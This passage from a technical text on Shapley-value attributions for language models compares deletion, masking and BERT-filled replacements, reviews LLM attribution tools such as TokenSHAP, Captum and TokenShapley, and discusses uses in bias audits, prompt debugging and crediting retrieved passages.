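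Harbecke and Alt compared their scores with those from deletion. The average correlation was 0.52 on film reviews, 0.60 on pairs of sentences and only 0.25 on judgements of acceptability. The choice of replacement therefore matters in practice, but a low correlation doesn't show which method is better.

#### When the replacement corrects the sentence

BERT had trouble replacing words in the acceptability task because it had learned mostly from grammatical text. Given "The person confessed responsible", it often replaced "confessed" with "is", which corrected the sentence. Among sentences that the classifier had judged correctly with high confidence, Harbecke found that the average score of a word was 0.275 in unacceptable sentences and 0.038 in acceptable ones.

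This is the English counterpart of the bracket puzzle. If the original sentence and every replacement are grammatical, the output hardly changes and no word gets much credit. Jumelet and Zuidema suggested running the missing observational test on English with a masked language model. To work as intended, that model would also have to produce unacceptable sentences about as often as they occur in the data. Harbecke likewise suggested adapting the language model to the task.

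#### What carries over to Shapley values

Neither method computes Shapley values, because each removes one word at a time and keeps the others. The difference $v_{\text{obs}}(N)-v_{\text{obs}}(N\setminus\{i\})$ is what word $i$ adds when all the other words are already present, and it has a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley value for a sentence of $n$ words. In a 20-word sentence, the other 95% of the weight goes to coalitions missing at least two words.

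Kim and colleagues extend their method to several gaps by filling them one at a time, so that the new words stay related. Harbecke and Alt mention combining their method with SHAP, but warn that the language model's errors could grow as more words are missing. When only "keys" remains of "the keys near the cabinets", BERT has little context for filling the gaps, whereas in the experiments with one gap it had the rest of the sentence. Good replacements for one gap are therefore weak evidence that a masked language model can supply a full observational Shapley explanation.

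### A limit on the scores of predictable words

Suppose the language model restores the original word with probability $q$, and let $m$ be the classifier's average output for the other replacements. The word's score when it is the only one removed is

$$f(x)-\bigl[q\,f(x)+(1-q)\,m\bigr]=(1-q)\bigl(f(x)-m\bigr)$$

If the classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, a word's score can't exceed $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability that the language model restores the word. When $q$ is 0.95, the score is at most 0.05, even if changing the word to any other would reverse the prediction.

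"Keys" in Model A reaches this limit. When "cabinets" is present, observational replacement draws a plural first noun with probability 0.9. Model A outputs 1 for a plural first noun and 0 for a singular one, so adding "keys" last raises the expected output by exactly 0.1, although it is the only word the model uses.

The limit applies to differences in probability but not to differences in log-odds, which Kim and colleagues used. Suppose the original output is 0.999, the language model restores the word with probability 0.95, and every other replacement gives an output of 0. The average output is then about 0.949, and the word still gets a large score of about 5.7 in base-2 log-odds.

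It doesn't apply to the full Shapley value either. In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT restored "hot", "air" and "balloons" with probabilities of 0.9997, 0.988 and 0.963 when each was the only word missing. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the text contains "hot" and 0 otherwise. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the language model always restores the missing words if any of the three is present, and never produces "hot" if all three are missing. Removing one word at a time then gives each of the three a score of 0. In the observational Shapley calculation, whichever of the three is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets ⅓.

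Averaging over coalitions therefore gives "hot", "air" and "balloons" equal credit, although the classifier does not use the last two. An interventional explanation would give "hot" all the credit, as long as the random replacements never produced it.

Harbecke defends low scores for predictable words by arguing that these words add little information to the rest of the sentence. This is true, but a low score for that reason doesn't show whether the classifier uses the word "hot". Testing that requires changing the word and observing the effect on the output, however unlikely the change is.

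### The critique in *Double Trouble*

Kim and colleagues reported that BERT's replacements gave better explanations than padding. They replaced up to a fifth of the words in film reviews, starting with the highest-scoring, and used words from BERT to keep the reviews natural. They then measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A smaller area means that confidence fell faster and the ranking was better. The area was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 with an unknown-word token and 0.528 with padding.

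Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) objected in *Double Trouble* that this test uses BERT to remove words, as does the method it evaluates. They repeated the test and added a version that deletes the words instead. They also tested deletion-based explanations, which Kim and colleagues had left out. The table gives the areas for a BERT classifier, with the best in each row in bold.

| Task | How the test removes words | BERT replacements | Padding | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
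|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | **0.424** |
| Film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | **0.492** | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | **0.251** |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces them using BERT | **0.282** | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

In every row, the best explanation removes words in the same way as the test. BERT's replacements ranked last when the test deleted words and first when it used BERT, so the test can't show which of the two is better. The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues had a similar flaw. It replaced features with their averages, which favoured interventional scores by construction.

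Kim and colleagues also had evidence that this objection doesn't affect. The film-review data include people's ratings of individual words, and the words rated neutral got an average score of 0.053 with BERT's replacements and 0.175 with padding. But a neutral word may get a low score just because it is predictable.

#### Tests that don't favour either method

Pham and colleagues compared BERT's replacements with deletion in three other ways. In the first, they removed the highest-scoring words from all the film reviews, trained new classifiers on what was left and measured their accuracy, which should fall most when the removed words are important. Removing the top 10% of words lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% for the explanations based on deletion and to 76.2% for those based on BERT. Removing random words lowered it to 89.2%. The difference between deletion and BERT favoured deletion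 and was the only statistically significant one in six comparisons.

A classifier trained on incomplete text learns how well the remaining words predict the label, which is close to what observational values measure. We would expect this test, if anything, to favour BERT's replacements, so it is more informative that they did not perform best.

In the second comparison, explanations based on deletion matched the words that people marked as important more closely overall. The difference was small for film reviews and large for a reading task with texts of about 300 tokens. Such agreement is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because people mark the words that justify an answer, and the classifier may have relied on other words.

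The third comparison randomized the weights in the classifier's final layer, which should change its explanations. On film reviews, 71% of the scores based on deletion changed sign, compared with 62% of those based on BERT. Pham and colleagues attribute this difference to predictable words, whose BERT-based scores stay near zero whatever the classifier does. BERT's first choice was the original word 49% of the time on film reviews and 65% of the time on the reading task. In these cases, BERT gave the original word an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86.

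Pham and colleagues conclude from the figure of 0.81 that the score of a typical restored word can't exceed 0.19. This limit would hold for differences in probability, but they tested scores in log-odds, which can exceed it. The scores based on BERT were still smaller on average for film reviews and much smaller for the reading task.

#### Many missing words

Pham and colleagues also give a practical reason why natural replacements may not help when only one word is missing. Deleting one word lowered the film-review classifier's accuracy by only 3.5 points, so the slightly broken sentences had little effect on it. Deleting about half the words, as the explanation method LIME does, lowered accuracy by 16.4 points.

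They therefore tested a version of LIME that fills the gaps using BERT. After removing the top 30% of words and retraining, accuracy was 70.8% with this version and 77.5% with ordinary LIME, so this version had found more informative words. It also did better at 10% and 20%, but it agreed slightly less well with the words people had marked.

This is the paper's most relevant experiment for Shapley values because LIME, like Kernel SHAP, fits scores to the outputs for many altered texts, most of them with several gaps. The result suggests that natural replacements are more useful in a Shapley calculation than in leave-one-out. However, this version of LIME filled each gap with only BERT's most likely word. An observational Shapley value averages over all the plausible words, so the experiment didn't test observational values directly.

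### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 used BERT-sized classifiers, and most removed one word at a time. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, also uses BERT but compares random and conditional replacements within the Shapley calculation itself. The main example is the review "plot is fun but confusing", which the classifier rates as negative. Lu treats "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun" as the correct order from most to least negative. Language researchers proposed rankings of the words, and this one did best in a quantitative test.

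With both kinds of replacement, "confusing" and "fun" ranked as the most influential words, but "plot" and "but" often ranked in the wrong place. Lu attributes these errors to replacement words that themselves affect the rating. When "brief" replaced "confusing", the classifier's negative output was 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief" and 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief". Adding "plot" to this coalition therefore seems to make the review less negative, although Lu ranks "plot" as the second most negative word.

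Whether this is an error depends on what we want to compare "plot" with. The figures correctly show that "practice" makes the classifier's rating of this sentence more negative than "plot" does. They are misleading only if a missing word should have no influence on the rating. Lu prefers such neutral replacements, ideally words that leave the probability of the label unchanged, and proposes weighting replacements by uncertainty about the label. The scores would then compare each word with a neutral one, instead of with the words that usually appear in its place, as observational scores do.

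Lu also advises against large samples of conditional replacements, arguing that they ignore the relations between words just as random replacements do. This could happen if enlarging the sample meant adding less probable candidates and counting all candidates equally. If each candidate is drawn according to its probability, a larger sample only makes the estimate of the observational value more precise.

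#### Using the language model's own probabilities

For a large language model, the model itself can supply the replacements. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this for one prompt token at a time. They use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible token is, given the prompt on both sides of the gap. They then average the probability of the model's response $r$ over these tokens and compare it with the probability given the full prompt $p$:

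$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r\mid p\text{ without token }i)}$$

A score of zero means that knowing the token doesn't change how likely the response is. The method needs no second model such as BERT, so it avoids the errors one would add. It does need probabilities from the model being explained, which many commercial services don't fully provide.

Predictable tokens also can't have large positive scores here. If the model restores the original token with probability $q$, the average in the denominator is at least $q\,P(r\mid p)$, so $A_i$ can't exceed $-\log q$. For $q=0.95$, this is about 0.05 in natural logarithms. A token that makes the response less likely can still have a large negative score.

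Shilpika and colleagues also report the entropy of each token's distribution given the rest of the prompt, which helps with this problem. Entropy is low when the token is easy to predict. If a token has a low score and high entropy, many other tokens could have replaced it and the response would have been about as likely on average. If both are low, the token may have scored low only because it was predictable, and we would have to change it to find out whether the model uses it.

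Shilpika and colleagues applied the method to eight models and seven prompts. The method removes one token at a time, so their results don't show how observational and interventional Shapley values would compare on those models. Fixed replacements also remain common. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, from August 2026, describes replacing a word with a mask token as standard for text.

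## Reading token attributions for large language models

Most popular tools for explaining large language models delete the tokens treated as missing or replace each one with the same filler, rather than drawing replacements from a distribution. Their scores are therefore closer to baseline explanations than to observational or interventional ones, even when the tool has "SHAP" in its name. The tools also differ in how they turn the model's reply into a number, which can change the scores as much as the handling of missing tokens does.

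### How the tools remove a token

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes the missing tokens, joins the rest and has the model write a new reply. As we saw with "not very good", deletion also moves the later tokens closer to the start. Suppose a model always repeats the second word of its prompt, and we want to know why it replied "blue" to "red blue green". With deletion, it replies "blue" only if "red" and "blue" are both present, so each gets half of the credit. With a filler that keeps the words in position, "blue" gets all of it. "Red" gets half under deletion only because its presence keeps "blue" in second place. Removing a word moves only the words after it, so this side effect can affect the credit for early words more.

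TokenSHAP's scores also differ from Shapley values. For each token, the tool averages the payoff over the sampled coalitions that contain it and subtracts the average over those that don't. This weights every coalition equally, whereas the Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight. With all coalitions included, the result is essentially the Banzhaf value, a related rule whose scores need not add up to the total payoff. At the setting that needs the fewest model calls, the tool uses only the coalitions that omit exactly one token, so it ranks the tokens exactly as leave-one-out does.

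To test the method, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into ordinary instructions. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. But randomly assigned scores also gave a difference of 0.017, where we would expect zero, which makes the result less clear. An inserted word can also change the reply, in which case it should score high.

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) leaves the missing tokens in the text but sets the attention to them to zero, so other positions take no information from them. It explains the next token's probability and uses only coalitions that follow the sentence's grammar, starting from its main word. If we apply this rule to the two nouns of Model A, with "keys" above "cabinets" in the grammar, "keys" can only be added first. Using the observational values, "keys" gets 0.5 and "cabinets" gets the average of 0.4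 and 0, which is 0.2. The scores add up to 0.7, but the two nouns together raise the output by only 0.5, so SyntaxShap does not satisfy the efficiency axiom.

Amara and colleagues say they chose zero attention to match the SHAP library. To our knowledge, the library's text explainer instead replaces the word with a mask token, or with an ellipsis if the model has no mask token. Zero attention and token replacement are both fixed ways of removing a word, so both give baseline explanations. *TextGenSHAP* is also a baseline method, because it always uses padding.

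Captum, an explanation library from Meta, lets the user choose what replaces a missing player. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The user marks the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as players. According to Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, the library deletes a missing player by default, replacing it with an empty string. The user can instead supply one replacement for each player, such as "Sarah" for "Dave" and "Seattle" for "Palm Coast", or a list of replacements to sample from.

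Sampling from lists gives an interventional explanation. In the tutorial's example, the tool changes the name and pronoun together, and the city and state together, so it never produces "Seattle, FL". But it draws each group separately, so the choice of city doesn't depend on the occupation.

| Tool | How it removes a token | Payoff | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | Deletion | Similarity of a new reply to the original | None of the three |
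| SyntaxShap | Zero attention | Probability of a fixed next token | Close to baseline |
| SHAP library | Fixed mask | Depends on the model the user supplies | Baseline |
| TextGenSHAP | Padding | Which answer the model generates | Baseline |
| Captum, default for templates | Deletion | Log-probability of a fixed reply | None of the three |
| Captum, one stand-in each | Fixed text | Log-probability of a fixed reply | Baseline |
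| Captum, sampled stand-ins | Random text | Log-probability of a fixed reply | Interventional |

None of these is observational.

### Keeping the reply or generating a new one

Suppose the prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast and is a lawyer. His favourite hobby is", and the model replies "golf". We treat "Palm Coast" and "lawyer" as the players and invent some probabilities.

| Details present | Probability of "golf" | Most likely reply |
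|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | "hiking" |
| "Palm Coast" | 0.40 | "golf" |
| "lawyer" | 0.35 | "reading" |
| Both | 0.60 | "golf" |

The payoff can be the probability of a fixed reply, "golf". "Palm Coast" then gets an attribution of 0.225 and "lawyer" gets 0.175. Alternatively, the model can generate a new reply for each coalition by always taking the most likely word, with a payoff of 1 if the reply is "golf" and 0 otherwise. "Palm Coast" then gets 1 and "lawyer" gets 0.

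The fixed reply shows how much each detail supports "golf". The regenerated reply shows which details determine whether the user sees "golf" at all. "Lawyer" makes "golf" more likely in both orders but never changes the most likely reply between "golf" and something else, so its zero doesn't mean that the model ignores it. (If the model sampled its replies at random, the regenerated payoff would average out to the probability of "golf", and the two explanations would agree.)

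Longer replies also need a measure of how similar two replies are. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call any rule that turns text into a number a "scalarizer" and compare several. TokenSHAP's rule counts shared words, giving more weight to rarer ones. With equal weights, "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" have a similarity of 0.89, while "The drug is safe" and "You can take it without risk" have a similarity of 0. A prompt word that reverses the advice could therefore get a much lower score than one that only changes the phrasing.

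*TextGenSHAP* treats the prompt's tokens as voters and keeps a separate tally for each answer, so it does not have to measure similarity. In the example, "Palm Coast" gets 1 for "golf", and "lawyer" gets 0.5 for "reading", because adding "lawyer" first changes the reply from "hiking" to "reading". The tallies count only increases, so a token gets no negative score for making an answer less likely. The full prompt does not produce the reply "reading", so a reader has to check which answer each score belongs to.

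Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* shows that the default payoff for a fixed reply is the reply's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. mindfulmodeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes how to explain such a reply one token at a time, leaving the earlier reply tokens in place. If the reply is "Paris, the capital of France", the word "France" is very likely after "Paris, the capital of" whatever the prompt contains. The prompt's words then get little credit for "France", even if they led the model to begin with "Paris".

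If the user supplies no reply, Captum generates up to 25 tokens without random sampling and explains those. For commercial models that don't report probabilities, mindfulmodeler points out that we can still compute Shapley values from the model's chosen token, but they will be rougher because we only notice when the most likely token changes. In the hobby example, this would hide the effect of "lawyer".

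### An earlier study of pairs of words

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) also uses a fixed filler, to measure how words in a prompt interact in GPT-2 (2019) and BERT (2018). It replaces one word with padding, then the other, then both, and applies the formula we used for the two nouns of Model B. All the other words stay in place, so each figure describes one coalition rather than an average over many.

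Interactions were weaker between words that were far apart, or far from the word being predicted. Among pairs at the same distance, words with a close grammatical link tended to interact more, especially in BERT. Words in the same fixed expression, such as "break a leg", interacted more than average at all distances in BERT, but mainly at longer distances in GPT-2.

These results show that the interactions follow some linguistic structure, but GPT-2 and BERT may react differently to padding, which makes the comparison between them less reliable. The results are also mainly of historical interest now, since both models are far smaller than current ones.

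### TokenShapley and stored hidden states

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the source of a particular word in a reply, such as a date, in the documents the model was given. The method doesn't remove any text from the prompt. Its players are stored pairs, one for each token in the documents. Each pair consists of the token and a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text before the token.

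To explain a token in the reply, the method computes the hidden state just before that token and finds the most similar stored hidden state. In the experiments, the value of a coalition is 1 if the closest pair in it contains the token being explained, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reply gives the year "1901", and the three closest pairs, starting with the closest, contain "1901", "1903" and "1901". The payoff is 1 if the closest pair is present, or if the third is present without the other two. Averaging over the six orders in which the pairs can be added gives scores of 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The "1903" pair gets a negative score because adding it to the third pair alone changes the payoff from 1 to 0.

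The language model doesn't run again for any coalition, and removing a pair leaves all the other hidden states unchanged, so this game differs from all three of our versions. The method is fast and avoids unnatural text, but its scores describe a search through stored states, not how the model's reply would change if part of a document were removed.

Only pairs with the same token as the reply can get a positive score. A passage that gives the date in words, such as "the first year of the century", gets no credit for "1901". The word "Physics" in a passage about the prizes also gets no credit, although it may be why the model chose that date.

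TokenShapley is good at finding labelled sources. With Llama 3, it identified the correct passage for 92.5% of marked words on one dataset and 82.2% on another, compared with 83.9% and 70.8% for a method that directly compares hidden states. But those labels record where people found the answer, which may not be what the model relied on. Using news summaries, Xiao and colleagues removed the sentences with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the summary fell. It fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and by 1.38 for ContextCite, which fits its scores to the effects of removing random sentences. The comparison favours ContextCite because it optimises this measure directly, but removal is also the relevant test of what the model relied on.

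### When the answer is already in the model's weights

A model can often answer a question from what it learned in training, so a document containing the same answer may have no effect on the reply. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a programming command that works in one version of a software package. A page of documentation supports the model's answer, but removing the page does not change the answer if the model learned the command in training.

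One study tested four attribution methods, including TokenShapley and ContextCite, on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from texts later used to train the models further and three based on texts left out of that training. The researchers compared how each method ranked the passages before and after the extra training, using a scale that gives most weight to the top places and on which 1 means identical. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. We calculate that two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.3, so some of the before-and-after rankings had little in common.

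Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure because they think a passage that supports an answer should get credit whether or not the model has already learned it. We partly disagree. If a model no longer depends on a passage, a method that measures dependence should give that passage a lower score. The lower score is an error only if we read it as a measure of how well the passage supports the answer.

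They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the extra training. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance, and the best result was 52%. The labels may partly explain this, since the models could have learned the contents of the other passages in their original training. Trinh and colleagues attribute the problem to the removal of text. TokenShapley removes stored pairs instead, and its scores changed only slightly after the extra training, but it didn't separate the passages reliably either.

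If a model gives the correct answer with the same probability for every set of passages, every coalition has the same value, and all the passages get zero in both observational and interventional explanations. This can happen because the model can answer without the passages or because it never finds the answer. Reporting the value of the empty coalition, which is the probability of the correct answer with no passages, distinguishes these cases. If it is 0.95, the model didn't need the passages, and if it is 0.05 and stays there with all of them present, they didn't help.

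### Four uses

#### Checking for a protected attribute

Suppose a language model scores job applications, and we want to know whether it uses gender. One application says "He captains the rugby team". The model scores it 1 for rugby or 0 for netball, whatever the pronoun. If rugby is more common among male applicants, observational Shapley values still give "he" credit, just as they gave gender credit when the removals company hired on lifting alone. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the score depends on the pronoun.

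The interventional version, with realistic replacements for the words that reveal gender, is the right one here. A score that differs from zero by more than sampling error shows that changing those words changed the output for some of the altered applications. A score of zero is weaker evidence, because effects in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for Model B with two singular nouns as the baseline. We should therefore look at the individual changes in output as well as their average.

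If several words reveal the attribute, we should also change them together. When a model's output depends only on the pronoun, testing the name alone gives zero, and the attribute seems to have no effect. Miglani and colleagues scored the name and pronoun separately. For the word "golfing", "Dave" got 0.47 and "His" got 0.22. For "cooking", they got −0.45 and −0.26. These scores are differences in log-probability, so their sums correspond to roughly doubling the probability of "golfing" and halving that of "cooking".

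That is evidence of a gendered association in one prompt. But a name can also suggest age or ethnicity, so a high score for "Dave" doesn't prove that gender is the cause. Comparing many male and female names would help separate gender from these other associations. The figures for "cooking" also depend on the fixed reply, in which golf and hiking came before it.

#### Finding proxies

The rugby model does not use the word "he" but still favours men. A proxy can be harder to find in text than in a table, because many phrases may reveal the same attribute and the attribute itself may not appear as a word. If we know the applicants' genders from another source, we can compare the model's average output for men and women, as we did with the removals company's acceptance rates. These averages are the observational values of gender alone, and they can differ greatly even when the interventional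 score for "he" is zero.

To find which phrases cause the gap, we need the interventional scores of the other words, which show that the model uses "rugby". We then check whether rugby is more common in the men's applications. If it is, we can replace the sport with a neutral phrase in every application and measure the gap again. In this example the gap disappears, so the sport was the only proxy.

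Observational scores are a poor way to identify the phrase responsible for the gap. We could remove a high-scoring word such as "scrum" without reducing the gap, because the model doesn't use the word and it only often appears near "rugby". A high observational score for "he" also doesn't show whether the model uses that word directly or relies on a proxy for it. A score of zero doesn't prove that there is no gap, because a Shapley score averages over many coalitions.

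#### Debugging a prompt

A developer deciding whether to keep an instruction can delete it, so deletion is a natural way to represent its absence. The players should be whole instructions or examples, because nobody would deploy a prompt with half of its words missing. The payoff should be based on regenerated replies if the developer cares only about the final answer, or on a fixed reply if small changes in confidence matter.

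Leave-one-out tests the effect of a single deletion, but it can miss that two instructions have the same effect. If a prompt contains "Answer in English" twice, removing either one changes nothing, whereas the Shapley calculation divides the credit between them. An instruction with a Shapley score near zero may still be worth keeping, because its benefit in the full prompt can be offset in the score by harm in shorter versions.

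Miglani and colleagues scored four example reviews in a prompt that asked a model to classify a favourable film review. All four had negative scores for the reply "Positive", from −0.04 to −0.28, and the largest reduction came from a positive example. The scores add up to −0.56, so the examples together multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 0.57. If that probability was 0.99 without them, it would be 0.56 with them, and the model's answer wouldn't change. A developer should test other reviews before removing the examples, because these scores explain only one prediction.

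A high score doesn't show that the model followed an instruction. Amara and colleagues looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral 7B ignored a negation when supplying the last word, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of cases. The negation affected the probability of the last word, but the word the model produced still contradicted it.

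Observational filling could lead the developer to remove an essential instruction, because a predictable instruction, like a predictable word, gets little credit when it is added last. Interventional filling might randomly replace "Answer in English" with "Answer in French". The score would then measure the instruction's effect relative to a conflicting instruction, when the developer wanted to compare it with no instruction.

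#### Crediting retrieved passages

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the best passages to a language model along with the user's question. We can find out which passages the answer depended on by keeping the answer fixed and removing whole passages. This leaves normal sentences but moves the later passages, and *TextGenSHAP* cites evidence that a model's accuracy depends on where the correct passage is. Replacing a removed passage with one of similar length from another search keeps the positions roughly the same and gives an interventional explanation.

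A high score shows that the passage made this answer more likely. It doesn't show that the passage is true or even that it supports the answer, because a misleading passage can also change an answer. A score of zero doesn't justify removing a citation, since the model may have learned the same fact in training. To decide whether to cite a passage, we have to read it and check whether it supports the claim.

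An observational explanation can give little credit to a passage that the model used, because the text that replaces the passage may contain the same information. For example, if the other passages are about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the replacement will often also mention its winner, Röntgen.

*TextGenSHAP* used its scores to reorder search results. On one set of questions, this raised a measure of how early the relevant passages appeared from 84.2 to 88.5. Ranking by the model's attention weights reached 88.4, so the Shapley calculation added almost nothing over attention. On a second set with human labels, the Shapley ranking lowered the measure from 80.2 to 77.3, which the paper attributes to the labels covering only ten passages per question. When a language model supplied extra answers for judging relevance, the measure rose from 84.5 to 86.4. In the first and last of these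 tests, a passage counted as relevant if it contained a correct answer. The results show that the scores can help find useful passages, but not that they identify the passages the model relied on.

### What to report with the scores

A published attribution should state what happened to each missing token, because naming SHAP alone doesn't specify this. If the method deletes tokens, the report should mention that later tokens change position. If it uses a filler, the report should give the exact token or text. If it draws replacements at random, the report should give their source and say whether the draw depended on the words present and whether several gaps were filled jointly. For an observational explanation, the report should also name the model that filled the gaps and give some evidence that its replacements were realistic.

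The report should also list which tokens were grouped into players, give the reply being explained, and say whether the method kept that reply or generated a new one. It should include the payoffs for the full prompt and the empty coalition, so that readers can check the attributions' total and see whether the model needed the prompt's details. It should also give the number of coalitions and replacements sampled, with an estimate of the error.

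For the prompt about Dave, a sufficient description might read: "We scored the log-probability of the fixed reply 'golf'. The players were the name with its pronoun, the city with its state, and the occupation. For each of 500 random orders, we drew a replacement for each player from a published list, independently of the other players, and kept it throughout that order. The log-probability was −0.5 with all the original details and −1.6 with all of them replaced. The standard error of each score was below 0.05."
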